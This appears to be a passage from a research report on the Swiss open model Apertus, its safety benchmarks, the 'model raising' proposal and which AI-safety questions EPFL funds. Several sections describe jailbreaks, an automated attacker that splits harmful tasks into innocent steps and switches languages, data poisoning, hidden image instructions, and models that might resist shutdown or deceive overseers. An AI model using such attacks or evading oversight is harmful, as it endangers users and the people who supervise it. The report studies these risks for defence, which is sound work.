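To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the trained models the beginning of each passage and scored how closely the continuation matched the original, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The 70B model had memorised almost nothing word for word. When it always chose the most likely next token, it averaged 0.178 on passages absent from its training data and 0.188 on those included 128 times.

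Of the 10,672 planted passages, 22 were exceptions, scoring at least 0.7, and all came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these with slightly different line breaks or spacing. A single extra token changes the calculation, so the gaps fall in different places and the model can learn from one copy the words left out of another. The method is therefore weakest for the texts that people copy most. Song lyrics and news agency reports are probably vulnerable for the same reason, and unlike Shakespeare's plays they are often under copyright. The test also looked only for exact wording, so a model could pass it and still reveal a private fact in different words.

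### Languages and the charter

The initial training data covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. Later training covered 149 languages. For Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers, the team collected nearly 47,000 examples in six written varieties. Apertus 70B scored 44.7 at translating the standard variety into German, while Meta's same-sized Llama 3.3 scored 35.6. For a public institution in a country with four national languages, serving small languages is part of being trustworthy. Serving them also makes safety harder, because a model may comply with a translated request that it would refuse in English.

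The team set out the model's values in the Swiss AI Charter, a document of about two pages. Its 11 articles cover topics including accuracy, courtesy, preventing harm, privacy and collective decision-making. Article 10, the closest to AI safety, requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the AI develop no interests of its own, "including any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

The researchers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed. This is weaker support than it sounds, because few people would object to a chatbot being accurate and polite. A harder test would use a case where two articles conflict. For example, if a user wants frank information about a dangerous diet, preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy would call for different answers.

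To train Apertus to follow the charter, the team collected about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects. Apertus wrote ten answers to each prompt, and Llama and Qwen models wrote others. One of these Qwen models rated all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. In the final training, an answer's reward was the fraction of Apertus's ten answers whose scores it matched or beat, so an answer that matched or beat eight of them got 0.8. Training made high-reward answers more likely while limiting how far the model moved from its earlier behaviour.

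Apertus's training on Swiss values therefore relied partly on a Chinese company's model to interpret them. This training came last, after Apertus had acquired nearly all its knowledge.

### Safety tests of the first version

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran several English-language safety tests on Apertus and 18 other models. BBQ consists of questions that invite stereotyped answers. ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises implicitly hateful text. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, for example about weapons or cybercrime, put to the model first directly and then with jailbreaks, which are tricks people have invented to get around refusals.

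| Model | BBQ, % (higher is better) | ToxiGen, % (higher is better) | HarmBench, direct requests, % (lower is better) | HarmBench, jailbreaks, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.4 | 70.3 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 63.9 | 80.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B (fully open) | 66.3 | 82.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | 76.6 | 78.0 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 72.0 | 87.4 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
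| Qwen 2.5 72B (open-weight) | 70.8 | 86.2 | 13.1 | 10.1 |

Apertus was better than Llama at refusing direct requests, but simple tricks, known as jailbreaks, more than tripled the larger Apertus model's failure rate. EuroLLM is also fully open and scores nearly as high on the MMLU knowledge test (65.3%, compared with 69.6% for Apertus 70B), yet jailbreaks worked on it far less often, so being fully open doesn't explain Apertus's weakness. The Apertus team chose not to pursue jailbreak resistance. It argued that users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals anyway, so whoever offers the model to the public has to add a separate program that checks requests and answers.

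A fourth English test checks whether ordinary prompts lead to toxic text, and both Apertus models produced it in 0.2% of cases. The team used a tenth of the usual prompts and a different classifier, so this figure isn't comparable with published results for other models.

LinguaSafe was the only safety benchmark that covered languages other than English. It rates the severity of a model's harmful answers in 12 languages, and lower scores are better. The 70B model scored between 38 and 58, depending on the language and the type of harm. The LinguaSafe paper reports averages of 21 to 45 for other open-weight models, but calculates them differently. Apertus was no safer in English than in the other languages, and its worst fairness score was in English. The 12 languages include Serbian, Thai and Malay but none of Switzerland's four national languages, so a Swiss canton that wants to use the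 model in German or Italian can't tell from these results how safe it would be.

The team also tested a few serious risks by hand, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, medical disinformation, false claims about private people, and propaganda in languages with few speakers. It found room for improvement but no reason to delay the release. Such tests can catch obvious failures but can't reliably measure how often the model fails.

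None of these benchmarks measures whether a model working as an agent deceives its overseers or exceeds its permissions. They also don't measure how much retraining it takes to remove a model's refusals, so the study planned by the professor from the earlier sections would fill a gap.

### Apertus 1.5

The team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The team made this version by training the old models further, with 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. Public AI, the official international provider of Apertus, offers the smaller model on a website that doesn't require a login.

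Version 1.5 can process images and, experimentally, speech. It has an optional mode for reasoning before it answers, and it is better at using other programs. It can take in about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* adds that the team has made 16 compact models, called Apertus Mini, for computers with less memory.

Public AI says that version 1.5 follows the charter, now called the Apertus Charter, more closely, but its announcement included no measurements. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a technical report, followed in October.

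The 2025 scores don't carry over to version 1.5, because each new ability gives attackers another way to exploit the model. They can hide an instruction in a picture, or fill a long prompt with examples of a chatbot obeying harmful requests. A model that uses other programs can also do new kinds of damage, such as deleting a file. Anyone assessing version 1.5 should check whether the tests included images, long prompts and tools, and whether they covered the language people will use it in.

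Version 1.5 continues training from the old models, so it keeps what they learned. If a website's owner first blocked AI programs in 2026, the team could leave the site out of the new data, but the model would already have learned from it during the first 15 trillion tokens. Fully respecting the owner's wishes would require training from scratch.

### Who answers for harm

The developers leave most of the responsibility to whoever uses Apertus. They released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides no warranty and excludes most claims for damages, except where the law forbids this, as it may for gross negligence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warned that the model may produce false or toxic text, and said organisations should deploy it only after adapting it to their purpose and testing it further.

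Version 1.5 also has an Acceptable Use Policy. Users must accept the policy and the licence to download a text-only conversion of the small model, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site then grants access automatically, so nobody checks who they are or what they plan to do. The policy gives the developers grounds to complain if they learn of abuse, but it can't prevent it.

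The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents. If a translation error gave a resident the wrong deadline, the resident would complain to the canton, which chose the model and should have checked the translation. The canton would be unlikely to recover its costs from EPFL. If a criminal altered the model so that it no longer refused harmful requests and used it to write fraudulent emails, the criminal would be responsible, but the victims would probably never find out which model was used.

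The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the 70B model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations. By the usual rule of thumb, version 1.5 would have added about 0.8 × 10²⁴, so it also stays below the threshold, though a much larger successor might exceed it.

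The Swiss AI Initiative has become more cautious about what it promises for Apertus. In June 2026, it still advertised the model as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements", under the heading "Compliant at Scale". By November, it had changed the heading to "Responsible at Scale" and no longer mentioned the Act there. It doesn't appear to have explained why. The measures it listed were the same, so the change may only reflect legal caution, but an organisation that needs a compliant model should get its own legal advice.

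### What the team can learn from Lumo

A model's developers usually can't see what people do with it after downloading it. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), but a download doesn't show whether anyone used the model or what went wrong.

Proton's assistant Lumo has offered Apertus 1.5 since September 2026. According to Anchisi, Lumo encrypts conversations so that Proton can't read them. But users can choose to send anonymised feedback on an answer, which Proton may pass on to the researchers. Proton has tens of millions of users, so even if few respond, the team could receive far more examples than it could write itself. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, hopes the feedback will show where Apertus could be more useful and robust.

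User reports are likely to improve the model's usefulness most. A user who gets a clumsy translation or an invented train connection has a reason to report it. Someone who has obtained a convincing fraudulent email has no reason to, and someone who believes a false medical claim doesn't know there is anything to report. The researchers also can't see the conversations that nobody comments on, so if they received 200 reports of dangerous answers, they couldn't tell whether the model had given a thousand or a million.

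A laboratory that wants to measure safety in real use would have to do more, for example by paying volunteers to use Lumo for a month and share all their conversations, and having experts check the answers. That would give a failure rate for ordinary use without requiring Proton to weaken anyone's privacy.

### Raising a model instead of training it

Apertus learned its charter at the end of training, when most language models learn their values. Robert West, who heads EPFL's data science laboratory, thinks this is too late. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), which West co-wrote with researchers in Germany and Canada, compares the usual method to putting lipstick on a pig. The model first absorbs knowledge, habits of reasoning and a jumble of values from the web, and developers then add a thin layer of good behaviour. Attackers can get past this layer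 with a well-crafted prompt, and customers can damage it by accident when they retrain the model for a harmless purpose.

Aydin and colleagues want values to be part of the training data from the first token. They expect that the model's knowledge and values would then be much harder to separate. They propose five changes:

- A first-person perspective. Web text comes from millions of authors, and a model learns to imitate any of them, including the cruel ones. Developers would instead present everything as the experience of one "I". Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, they would insert a sentence in which the "I" says it is reading the novel today.
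- Lived experience. The "I" would reflect on what it reads or learn it from someone it trusts. After a biography of a scientist who invented data, it might consider how each lie made another one necessary.
- Social interaction. The data would include scripted conversations in which the "I" takes part as a pupil, friend or grandchild, so that the model practises kindness and doesn't only read about it.
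- A deliberate order. Developers usually shuffle the data. Under this proposal, the model would meet a simple definition of honesty first, then historical cases of corruption, and difficult dilemmas in medicine or journalism last.
- An early choice of values. The developers would have to decide what the model should value before training starts, because those values would shape all the data.

Nobody could rewrite trillions of tokens by hand, so an existing model would have to do it. This sounds circular, since the proposal assumes that existing models have only superficial values. Aydin and colleagues reply that such a model mostly misbehaves when someone manipulates it, and nobody would be manipulating it while it rewrote the data. That is a reasonable answer to jailbreaks, but not to faults that appear without an attacker. A teacher model with a subtle political bias, for example, could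 put that bias into every text the student model was trained on.

The rewriting would also take a lot of computation. A teacher with 8 billion parameters would need about a third as much computation to write 15 trillion tokens as a student of the same size would need to train on them. A teacher with 70 billion parameters would need about three times as much as the student's training. Adding one sentence before each text would take almost no computation, so it is sensible to test that first.

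The paper contains no experiments and is meant as food for thought. It concedes that early alignment may not be enough on its own. It cites encouraging earlier attempts by other researchers to use human preferences during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Its comparison with raising a child is a source of ideas and not evidence, since a language model has no body, family or childhood.

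Testing whether early values last longer requires full control of pretraining. A researcher who downloads Llama gets a model whose values were already shaped by data nobody outside Meta can see, and can only train it further. The researcher instead has to choose the data from the first token and train a second model on the original data for comparison. Both models should have the same size, number of tokens and later training, because otherwise any of these could explain the difference between them.

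The experiment would also need a third model, trained on text that the same teacher has rewritten neutrally. Text rewritten by a good teacher is likely to be clearer than web text, and that clarity might improve a model's behaviour even without an "I" or any moral lessons. The researcher could then retrain all three models on harmful answers, as the professor's first student plans to do, and count how many examples it takes before each one stops refusing. It would be strong evidence for the proposal if the raised model needed 5,000 examples and the other two needed 500. If all three stopped refusing at about 500, the values would be no deeper than before.

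Few universities could run this experiment at a realistic size, but Apertus makes it easier in Switzerland. Its data and code are public and already work on Alps, and a first attempt could use models with 1 billion parameters, which would need relatively little compute. The Swiss AI Initiative has already supported a project on a safer way of training models from scratch, a description that fits model raising well. If the method worked, a later version of Apertus could use it. The Apertus team already knows West and thanked him in its first report.

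But success could conflict with what Apertus is for. Its developers want hospitals, newsrooms and governments to adapt it to their own needs, while a raised model is supposed to resist changes to its values. Aydin and colleagues accept that such a model might not switch roles easily, and ask what use a flexible product is if a cunning prompt can turn it against its owner. That is a fair point about harmful changes, but a hospital may have good reasons to change a model's behaviour, for example so that it discusses overdoses frankly with doctors. The most useful model would resist harmful retraining but allow other changes, and nobody knows whether instilling values early would produce one.

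The first-person perspective could also conflict with Article 10 of the charter, which rules out a desire to go on existing. A model that learns everything as the experience of one continuous "I" might also learn that such an "I" usually has this desire. Researchers who test the method should therefore check for signs of self-preservation as well as for kindness.

### Does openness make a model safer?

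Jaggi described the first release as a blueprint for a trustworthy model, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*. The argument for openness is that outsiders can find faults that the developers missed and repair them without asking permission. A hospital that distrusts a closed model can only test its answers. With Apertus, it can also search the training data for the source of a false claim, compare earlier copies of the model to find when the fault appeared, and retrain its own copy.

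Some safety research depends on this access. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added a small number of poisoned examples to the training data so that researchers could study whether someone who controls a few web pages can influence a model. They published these examples along with the passages they had planted to test memorisation. Anyone can now check their results or try a better method, which outsiders could not do if the training data were secret.

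However, being able to inspect a model doesn't mean that anyone will. Searching 15 trillion tokens takes skill and computing time, and most people who download Apertus presumably just want to use it. The team has opened a public page where users can report dangerous or faulty answers, but finding faults that users don't notice would take someone with the time and money to look for them. If the team fixes a fault in the next version, people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it indefinitely, whereas a company that offers a closed model through its own website can replace it for everyone in a day.

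The same access lets anyone remove the safeguards. Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't dispute this. They argue that developers of open models can't rely on refusals and must instead control what the model learns, which is why they filtered the data before training. The reasoning is sound, because a model can't reveal what it has never learned. But their filters removed personal data, hateful text and the pages of owners who had objected, and weren't designed to remove knowledge about weapons. A filter for dangerous knowledge, like the one the professor's second student wants to test, would fit their argument better.

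A better defence of the release is that Apertus adds little danger to what already exists. The first 70B model scored 30.6% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science on which guessing would give 25%. Llama 3.3, which anyone could already download, scored 59.6%. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would have had no reason to choose Apertus. This defence weakens as Apertus improves, so the team should test for dangerous abilities again before each release and be willing to withhold a model whose dangerous abilities go well beyond those of models already public.

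The low scores also limit what safety researchers can learn from Apertus. The strongest AI agents can work on their own for hours and have broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A model that struggles with graduate-level science is unlikely to plan anything comparable, so its good behaviour would be no evidence about how stronger models behave. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, says Apertus is meant to be a trustworthy and transparent basis for organisations to build on, not to compete with the most advanced commercial models. This is a good reason to build Apertus, but it leaves research on the risks of the strongest models to the companies that own them and the government institutes that test them.

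Apertus is well suited to studying how models memorise text, how training data shapes their values and how retraining removes refusals, because researchers can change one part of the training and measure the effect. They would still have to repeat the measurements at several model sizes before assuming that a larger model behaves the same way. Studying whether an agent hides its intentions from a skilled supervisor would require a much stronger model, even if its owner kept the training data secret.

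## Judging the result: which safety questions get studied

Apertus is well suited to research on memorisation and retraining, but nobody at EPFL has to do that research. If professors neglect some safety questions, the cause may be their own interests and training, or the way other bodies distribute money, computing time and contacts. New funding rules would help only if that distribution is part of the cause.

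An institution shapes the research agenda if researchers would have studied something else without it. Nobody can observe what a professor who won a grant would have done without one, but outsiders can count the projects that got support, find out who paid for published papers, and compare explanations for the pattern. The order of events also helps, since a funder can't have inspired a study that was already under way, though it can enlarge one.

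### Counting the projects

The Swiss AI Initiative publishes the titles and academic leads of projects that have received its computing time. The list had 17 entries on 5 June 2026, and the initiative doesn't appear to have published a newer version.

One simple way to identify safety research is to look for project titles that mention safety or a safety problem such as misuse or alignment. Two of the 17 projects have such titles. One is "COMPL-AI++: An Evaluation Framework for LLM Safety and Compliance", led by Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich. The other is Robert West's project on model raising, whose subtitle includes "a path toward safe AI". Eight of the other 15 projects are about medicine or the natural sciences, from radiology to quantum physics.

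The share depends heavily on the rule:

| What counts as safety research | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title mentions safety | 2 of 17 | 12% |
| The same, plus the project behind Apertus | 3 of 17 | 18% |
| The same, plus every other project with a language model in its title | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Title mentions safety, among projects with a lead at EPFL | 1 of 14 | 7% |

It is reasonable to count Apertus because it had safety training and its leads include Ash and Gulcehre, who previously led alignment. But not every language model should count, since compressing a model or teaching it to read scans doesn't make it pursue the goals its developers intended. A fair estimate is therefore 12 to 18%.

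Safety projects' share of computing time may be lower than their share of the project list. The initiative's list doesn't give GPU hours, but training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million. If each of the other 16 projects used 500,000, the two with safety in their titles would have used 1 million of 14 million hours, or 7%.

Whether 12% is too little depends on the comparison. The initiative's fourth call named nine topics, and an even split of 17 projects would give each topic 1.9, so safety received about an even share. There is no particular reason to split projects evenly, though. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe would want far more than a ninth to go to safety, and an oncologist might want less.

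The list also seems to be incomplete, although the initiative describes it as full. In April 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative named nearly 120 people with large or small grants, and about 50 of them lead none of the 17 projects. Many of those 50 presumably have small grants that the list leaves out. Many safety experiments need little computing time, so one would expect to find more of them among the missing projects.

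The list also predates the results of the third call, which could add up to 17 large projects. With 17 more projects, the share would fall to 6% if none were about safety and rise to 18% if four were. Even without these gaps, the 17 projects already listed are too few for a precise percentage. If they were a random sample of what the initiative tends to fund, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 34%.

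Titles can also leave out safety work. The EPFL AI Center wants researchers to address safety within their health or robotics projects, but a radiology team that tests its model for unfair errors has no reason to mention this in the title. The count therefore best shows how many teams made safety their main subject.

### What COMPL-AI++ probably measures

The initiative lists only a title and two leads for COMPL-AI++. Its name suggests it extends COMPL-AI, a set of tests that ETH Zurich built with the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the start-up LatticeFlow AI.

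COMPL-AI is meant to help developers tell whether a language model meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Act is a legal text, so someone has to decide what to measure before a model can be tested for "robustness". The researchers therefore translated the law into technical requirements, then matched these with existing benchmarks. According to INSAIT, the framework contains 27 benchmarks and is free for anyone to use.

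Robustness, for example, could be tested by asking a model the same questions with and without spelling mistakes and counting how often its answers change. A developer would then get a separate result for each requirement, which is more useful than an overall grade because it shows what to fix.

The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations* reported that the researchers had found significant gaps in both the models and the benchmarks. The gaps in the benchmarks are the more awkward problem, because a model can fail a requirement that has no good test and still get a perfect score.

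New benchmarks are one remedy. The jobup.ch listing *Research Engineer COMPL-AI* advertised for engineers to add the latest benchmarks, write documentation and make the software easier to use. The contract was for four months, with a possible one-year extension. COMPL-AI++ may well be a larger version of this work.

A test of this kind helps a bank satisfy a regulator, but it is based on the duties that legislators wrote down. It would check whether an agent conceals its mistakes from a supervisor, for instance, only if somebody could connect that question to one of those duties. COMPL-AI++ could therefore measure a great deal about a model without addressing the harder questions about control.

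### Who paid for the papers

Acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than project titles, because researchers usually name everyone who contributed money or equipment. Six pieces of research show the range of safety work by people at EPFL or closely connected to it.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) studies how a conversation can persuade an AI agent to break its rules. The researchers built an automated attacker that splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and tries a different approach when the agent refuses. The attacker raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 16 to 32 and GPT-5.1's from 24 to 34, on a scale from 0 to 100 for how much of a harmful task the agent completed. It had up to ten plans per task and the researchers counted the best result, so part of the increase may come from having more attempts.

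Their tasks came from *AgentHarm* (2024), an earlier benchmark by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues that measures whether agents comply with malicious requests and can complete them. *OS-Harm* (2025), by Kuntz and colleagues, tests agents that operate a computer. According to Talokar and colleagues, it covers deliberate misuse, instructions that an attacker plants for the agent to find, and misbehaviour by the model itself.

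Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues built *JailbreakBench* (2024) to compare attacks on chatbots under the same conditions. The most effective attack they tested succeeded on 90% of harmful requests to Llama 2 and 78% of those to GPT-4.

The other two pieces of research are about training. One is the essay on model raising by Aydin and colleagues. In the other, EPFL and its partners in the Swiss AI Initiative produced tools and data for training models without using pages whose owners object.

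| Research | Question | Funders | Outside partners | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talokar and colleagues, 2026 | Can a conversation persuade an agent to do harm? | SNSF, ERC, Schmidt Sciences, Sony, Google, Coefficient Giving | Researchers in Tübingen and Bhubaneswar | Four A100 processors, Google Cloud credits, an engineering project with CSCS |
| Aydin and colleagues, 2025 | Would values learned early last longer? | SNSF | Researchers in Hamburg, Geesthacht and Toronto | None, as there were no experiments |
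| EPFL's training-data project | Can developers respect website owners' objections? | | | CSCS grant on Alps |
| OS-Harm, 2025 | Do agents that operate a computer cause harm? | | | |
| *AgentHarm*, 2024 | Will agents carry out malicious tasks? | | Britain's AI Security Institute, whose evaluation software it uses | |
| *JailbreakBench*, 2024 | How well do attacks and defences work on chatbots? | armasuisse, Google, Open Philanthropy, Amazon, the Sloan Foundation, American public funders | ETH Zurich and American universities | None named |

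Blank cells are unknowns, not signs that a project had no support. The funding is therefore clear for only three of the six.

The study of conversations had the most varied funding. Two of its funders, the SNSF and the ERC, let professors choose their topics, while two others, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, look for safety research. The Schmidt Sciences money came from a programme called AI2050, so the foundation has paid for AI research at EPFL, which is unclear from the university's list of donors. With so many funders, it would be hard to argue that any one of them determined the research question.

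Talokar and colleagues thanked Google for its help, but that support did not prevent them from publishing an embarrassing result for the company. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 46 on single harmful requests, the worst result of the five models. However, one published paper can't show whether researchers avoid other questions because they hope for Google's money.

The EPFL AI Center and C4DT do not appear in any of the three full acknowledgements. This fits their role as coordinators, because researchers rarely acknowledge introductions. But if the two bodies strongly influenced what safety researchers study, the acknowledgements would probably show more sign of it.

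The study also needed only modest computing power. The researchers ran the attacker, two judges and one of the target models themselves on four processors. Alps uses a different type of processor, so this part of the study probably ran elsewhere.

### Questions with many studies and questions with few

The evidence mostly supports the expectation that EPFL research covers robustness, privacy, compliance and behaviour in different languages well, agents and alignment in pretraining partly, and dangerous capabilities and loss of control hardly at all. It also suggests a few corrections.

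| Question | Coverage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone trick a chatbot into a harmful answer? | Good | JailbreakBench, studies of adaptive attacks |
| Can someone trick an agent into a harmful action? | Good | AgentHarm, OS-Harm, the study of conversations |
| Does a model reveal private or copied text? | Good | Apertus's memorisation tests, C4DT's privacy laboratories |
| Does a model comply with the law? | Good, mostly at ETH Zurich | COMPL-AI, the training-data project |
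| Is a model equally safe in every language? | Partial | The study of conversations, Apertus's tests |
| Which defences work? | Partial | JailbreakBench, three defences in the study of conversations |
| Can a model learn lasting values in pretraining? | Partial | West's project |
| Does an agent cause harm when nobody is attacking it? | Little | One part of OS-Harm |
| Could a model help someone build a weapon? | Little | Apertus's tests by hand |
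| Would a model deceive or escape its overseers? | None found | No title on the initiative's list |

Agents get more attention than expected. Three of the six pieces of research are about them, and all three deal with people who misuse or manipulate an agent. Much less work looks at agents that exceed their permissions on their own.

Switzerland's national languages are less well covered. Talokar and colleagues tested agents in English and six other languages, including French but not German, Italian or Romansh. They found no general tendency for agents to be less safe in languages with little training data. But with Gemini 3 Flash, the chance that a plan would succeed after each failed one was probably 4% to 64% higher in French than in English.

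According to the EPFL AI Center's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, attackers could become much more successful by switching languages between the steps of a plan. This matters more to a Swiss ministry than the average across languages does. A ministry that tests its agent separately in French and English would miss the problem.

Tarun, an EPFL doctoral student, told the EPFL AI Center that far more studies expose weaknesses than offer practical defences. His own paper, on which he is one of the lead authors, mainly presents an attack, but it also compares three simple defences on one model. The best, a set of safety instructions, reduced the completion of harmful tasks by about 37% and that of harmless tasks by about 6%. A filter built to detect malicious prompts reduced the completion of harmful tasks by less than 4%.

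Attacks are easier to turn into a paper than defences. An attack only has to work occasionally to succeed, and researchers can count how often it does. A defence has to work against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so new attacks may soon overturn a good result. The second doctoral student in the earlier example, who is looking for a training method that protects refusals, has chosen a harder field that fewer researchers work in.

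Whether the initiative studies dangerous capabilities depends on how they are defined. *AgentHarm* takes a model's skill into account, so an agent that agrees to a crime but carries it out badly gets a lower score. But the agent uses simple imitations of real tools. It might pretend to order a chemical, for instance, and the researchers could check whether it chose the right function and entered the right name, but not whether it could guide a person through making a weapon in a laboratory. Testing this requires specialists in biology or chemistry and careful control of the results, and there is no sign of such a project on the initiative's list.

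### Why the questions divide this way

The professors' existing expertise is the most convincing explanation for which safety questions get studied. Maksym Andriushchenko co-wrote JailbreakBench, AgentHarm, OS-Harm and the study of conversations, and each of the later benchmarks applies the same basic idea to a new kind of system. Antoine Bosselut, who heads the laboratory behind the study of conversations, also co-leads the Apertus project and another on multilingual models, so it is unsurprising that his group asked whether agents behave differently in Telugu.

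A professor can still move into safety mid-career. According to EPFL's *Robert West*, West now focuses on building AI that is "safe for humanity", though many of his awards come from a conference on the web and social media. He spent a sabbatical in 2024 and 2025 at Microsoft Research working on AI agents. The more important question may be what persuades a professor to make that move.

Open calls could also produce this pattern, because applicants choose the topics and the funded projects reflect who applied. EPFL has many more specialists in health, materials and robotics than in loss of control, so even a neutral committee would fund few projects on loss of control and would unintentionally preserve the existing balance.

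In the first phase of the Swiss AI Initiative, alignment and security were two of the 11 research areas, or 18%. After the change to open calls, the share was 12 to 18%, so the calls do not seem to have pushed safety aside. The comparison is weak because a research area is not the same as a project, and because the people stayed largely the same. Three of the four professors who led those two areas later co-led Apertus or COMPL-AI++. This again suggests that expertise affects which questions get studied more than the method of selection does.

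West's project is the best evidence that computing grants affect safety research. He and Aydin published an essay on AI alignment in the March 2025 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, so their interest predates any decision in the initiative's calls. Aydin and colleagues dated their proposal for model raising 22 June 2025, between the deadlines of the first and second calls, so the prospect of a grant could have encouraged them to write it. But a grant matters more for testing the proposal, which requires training models from scratch. The initiative therefore decided whether anyone could try to answer the question, though it probably did not choose the question.

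Funders' wishes only partly explain which safety questions Swiss researchers study. If they were decisive, the studies paid for by safety foundations should differ from those paid for by the SNSF, but the same paper often has both kinds of support. Switzerland has no large fund reserved for neglected questions, while Britain has one for alignment. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* put it at £27 million for some 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. If Switzerland opened a similar fund and professors soon started proposing work on loss of control, that would show that lack of money had been holding some of them back.

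Partners' needs are a strong explanation for why compliance gets studied. Companies need to show that their models meet legal requirements, and LatticeFlow sells a way to do so. Innosuisse supports the company's evaluation platform. According to Greater Zurich Area's *Innosuisse offers financial backing LatticeFlow's AI evaluation platform*, LatticeFlow had raised more than $17 million and partnered with the consulting firm KPMG. Petar Tsankov of LatticeFlow also has a grant from the Swiss AI Initiative, although the initiative doesn't say for which project.

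Still, the influence probably runs in both directions. The ETH research group that advertised the engineering job counts LatticeFlow among its six spin-offs. The researchers' expertise helped create the company, whose customers now provide a market for that expertise. No comparable business exists for testing whether a model would try to avoid being switched off, so researchers who study this have to rely on public money or foundations.

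Lack of access to unreleased models explains some gaps but not others. An outsider can't test a commercial model before its release unless the developer cooperates, and the most capable systems may stay private for months. The study of conversations used five models that were already available, and JailbreakBench used four. Few people at EPFL study whether an agent conceals its mistakes, or how much a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory, even though they could use available models for this too. The results might not apply to the newest systems.

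Researchers also leave EPFL, and their funding can follow them. Andriushchenko was an EPFL doctoral student when he led a study of adaptive attacks, according to EPFL AI Center's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?*. He and his colleagues found that tests using only existing attacks make models look much more robust than they are. By 2026 he worked in Tübingen. Open Philanthropy, which had supported him in 2024, still supported him there under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

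Tarun and Bosselut continued this line of research at EPFL after Andriushchenko left, and he contributed to the 2026 Tübingen study. A university that trains people for other institutions may do a lot for AI safety even if the share of its own projects on the subject never rises. His departure would have done more damage if nobody else at EPFL had known the field, as would be the case with a professor who was the only one studying loss of control.

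Expertise seems to explain which questions researchers at EPFL ask, while money and computing time seem to affect how far they get. Partners' influence is clearest on compliance. This ranking is tentative because most of the explanations predict the same pattern. For example, professors with a record in robustness apply for grants on robustness, attract companies interested in it and train students who continue the work.

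### How to find out more

Reading more acknowledgements would give a more reliable picture of the pattern but wouldn't establish its cause, because published papers come from researchers who found funding or needed very little. A sample of safety papers leaves out professors who wanted to study deceptive agents but failed to get a grant and went back to computer vision, and those who never applied because it seemed hopeless.

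The Swiss AI Initiative could provide some of the missing evidence with little effort by publishing how many proposals it received on each of its topics, how many it accepted and how many GPU hours it awarded. It could do this without identifying rejected applicants. If safety made up 12% of both the proposals and the accepted projects, the main obstacle would be a shortage of applicants, and the initiative should encourage more people to apply. If safety made up 30% of the proposals but still only 12% of the accepted projects, the reviewers and criteria would be worth examining, although the safety proposals might simply have been weaker.

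Interviews would help establish the order of events. A researcher could ask each author when the idea first came up, which funders had already turned it down, and what the group would have done without the grant. People don't always remember accurately, and few like to admit that they chose a topic because it was funded, so old proposals and emails would be a useful check.

The SNSF already runs the best experiment for testing how grants affect research, though unintentionally. When it draws lots between proposals of equal quality, the winners and losers should be alike on average. If the losers are studying the same questions five years later with fewer staff, grants affect how much research gets done, and if they have changed subject, grants also affect which research gets done. At the usual rate, lots would decide about 63 applications in a call as large as that of autumn 2025. Only a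 few of those would be about AI and perhaps none about safety, so the SNSF would have to combine many years of calls across all the sciences.

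## Comparison with the safety institutes of English-speaking countries

Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia have each set up a national body for AI safety, while Switzerland leaves the subject mainly to its universities. If Swiss professors neglect a safety question, funders can offer money for research on it and wait for someone to apply. A government can also hire researchers and assign them the question.

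### Four government institutes

Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading models before and after release, tell ministers and allied governments what they find, and look for ways to reduce the risks. According to its *About* page, its research areas include cyber-attacks, safeguards against misuse, alignment, the control of misaligned systems, autonomy, influence on people's views, and society's resilience. Research on autonomy includes whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

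Staff at the British institute have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). For example, they got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. The institute employs people to study both weapons and models escaping human control, while little research at EPFL deals with either.

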